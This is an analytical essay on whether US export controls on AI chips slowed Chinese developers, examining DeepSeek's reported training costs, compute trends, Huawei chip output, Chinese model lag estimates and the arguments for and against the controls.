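After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed, because a Chinese company had apparently matched the leading American developers for $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run of V3, the base model beneath R1. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have taken about 57 days with all the chips running. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. As DeepSeek said, the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Buying the chips instead of renting them would cost about $61 million, at an assumed $30,000 each.

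The 2022 rule let the H800 through, so people who support the controls read DeepSeek's success as evidence for a tighter threshold, the one officials adopted in 2023. Their argument is strong for that particular DeepSeek model, but it would be much less convincing if Chinese companies kept matching American ones for years after their H800s had become outdated.

Much of the saving was also in line with the existing trend. V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training used about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times as much. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for the same performance falls almost sevenfold in that time. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek's engineers beat that trend, but by far less than the headlines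 suggested.

If DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs, as some people suspect, R1 is weak evidence of how quickly the company could have developed such a model first.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had little to gain by making American policy look effective, so his statement is some of the best evidence that the controls had an effect, though it doesn't show how large the effect was.

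Most of the argument about DeepSeek is over how much more likely a release like R1 was if the export controls were not seriously slowing Chinese developers than if they were. An analyst who was 60% confident in late 2024 that the controls were seriously slowing them might have put the chance of such a release at 45% if that was true and 60% if it was false. The H800s are why the first number isn't lower. After the release, the analyst's confidence should fall to 53%. Someone who also started at 60% but had forgotten about the H800s and thought the release was twice as likely if the controls were failing would have dropped to 43%.

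### Chinese chips and the gap between models

Analysts can check how well the controls have worked since then by measuring how many chips China makes and how far its models trail American ones.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Even if each chip matched an H100, that would be just over 1% of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI later counted worldwide. Kessler was defending his own agency's policy, and some outside analysts gave much higher figures. His figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle in, rent abroad or already own.

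Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It had earlier estimated a lag of about three months for open-weight models from any country. The two estimates don't conflict, because they cover different sets of models, and both gaps may have changed as newer models came out.

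A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in resources. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds roughly to a fivefold gap, a four-month lag to a gap of about 2.5 times, and a 14-month lag to a gap of about 24 times.

The measured lag also leaves out a good deal. It starts when a company releases a model, and companies may hold back their best ones. Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks. Chip controls are more likely to limit serving hundreds of millions of users or running large numbers of AI researchers, which take far more hardware than matching one model's test scores. The size of Huawei's largest sites is therefore a better indicator for the second claim in the foundation's record, about China's own chips, than the release date of the next Chinese model.

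### The case for the controls and the case against

Buchanan defends the controls on the grounds that they gain time. He describes three competitions: to build the best models, to spread AI around the world, and to use it in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The lead in compute helps with only the first. He compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France had first but Germany used better in 1940. He would give the United States no credit for a lead in compute that it then wasted.

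Buchanan also thinks chips, chipmaking equipment and AI together were by far the most effective target available. Colleagues asked whether the government could find ten more technologies like this. It later took similar steps on biology equipment, but he knows of nothing else on the same scale. If he is right, an official list that treats many technologies as equally critical is misleading, because one or two entries offer much more leverage than all the others.

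Buchanan takes most seriously the objection that the government can't enforce chip export controls. Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has been short of money for years. Buchanan answers that the government could build the capacity. That is a reason to increase the budget, but a control should be rated on the enforcement it actually gets, so an official evaluating one before adoption should assume the bureau will have only its current inspectors.

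Controls also have drawbacks even when they work. NNCTA cites research on American inventions that the government kept secret during the Second World War. Secrecy protected sensitive technology, but it also held back commercial use and later inventions, with effects that lasted until at least 1960. Selling a chip reveals much less than publishing an invention, so the parallel is only partial. A more direct drawback is lost revenue, some of which Nvidia and the equipment makers could have spent on research. Restrictions may also speed up China's own chip industry.

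These arguments would be easier to settle if anyone knew what would have happened without the controls. Suppose the average measured lag is seven months, which is consistent with three possibilities. If the lag would have been three months without the controls, they added four. If it would have been seven anyway, they added nothing. If scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods that they wouldn't have found otherwise, the controls may even have shortened the lag.

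The effect of the export controls is hard to isolate because we can't observe how China would have developed without them, and too much else changed after 2022. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the first controls, American companies sharply raised their spending, and China put more public money into chips. NNCTA makes the general point that large, one-off policies rarely leave anything to compare them with, and that a correlation can't show what caused a result when so many other things change.

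Partial comparisons can still help. If an H100 costs much more to buy or rent in China than in Singapore, Chinese customers are short of chips, and the price difference roughly measures the shortage. If Chinese developers delay releases or limit the number of users because they lack hardware, while American companies of similar size don't, that is also evidence of a shortage. Neither comparison would show whether the extra months justified the controls.

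In October 2022, officials could also have written down how far behind they expected Chinese models to be in three years, with and without the controls, and how many AI chips they expected China to make. The forecasts might have been badly wrong, but people arguing about DeepSeek in 2025 could have compared its models with them.
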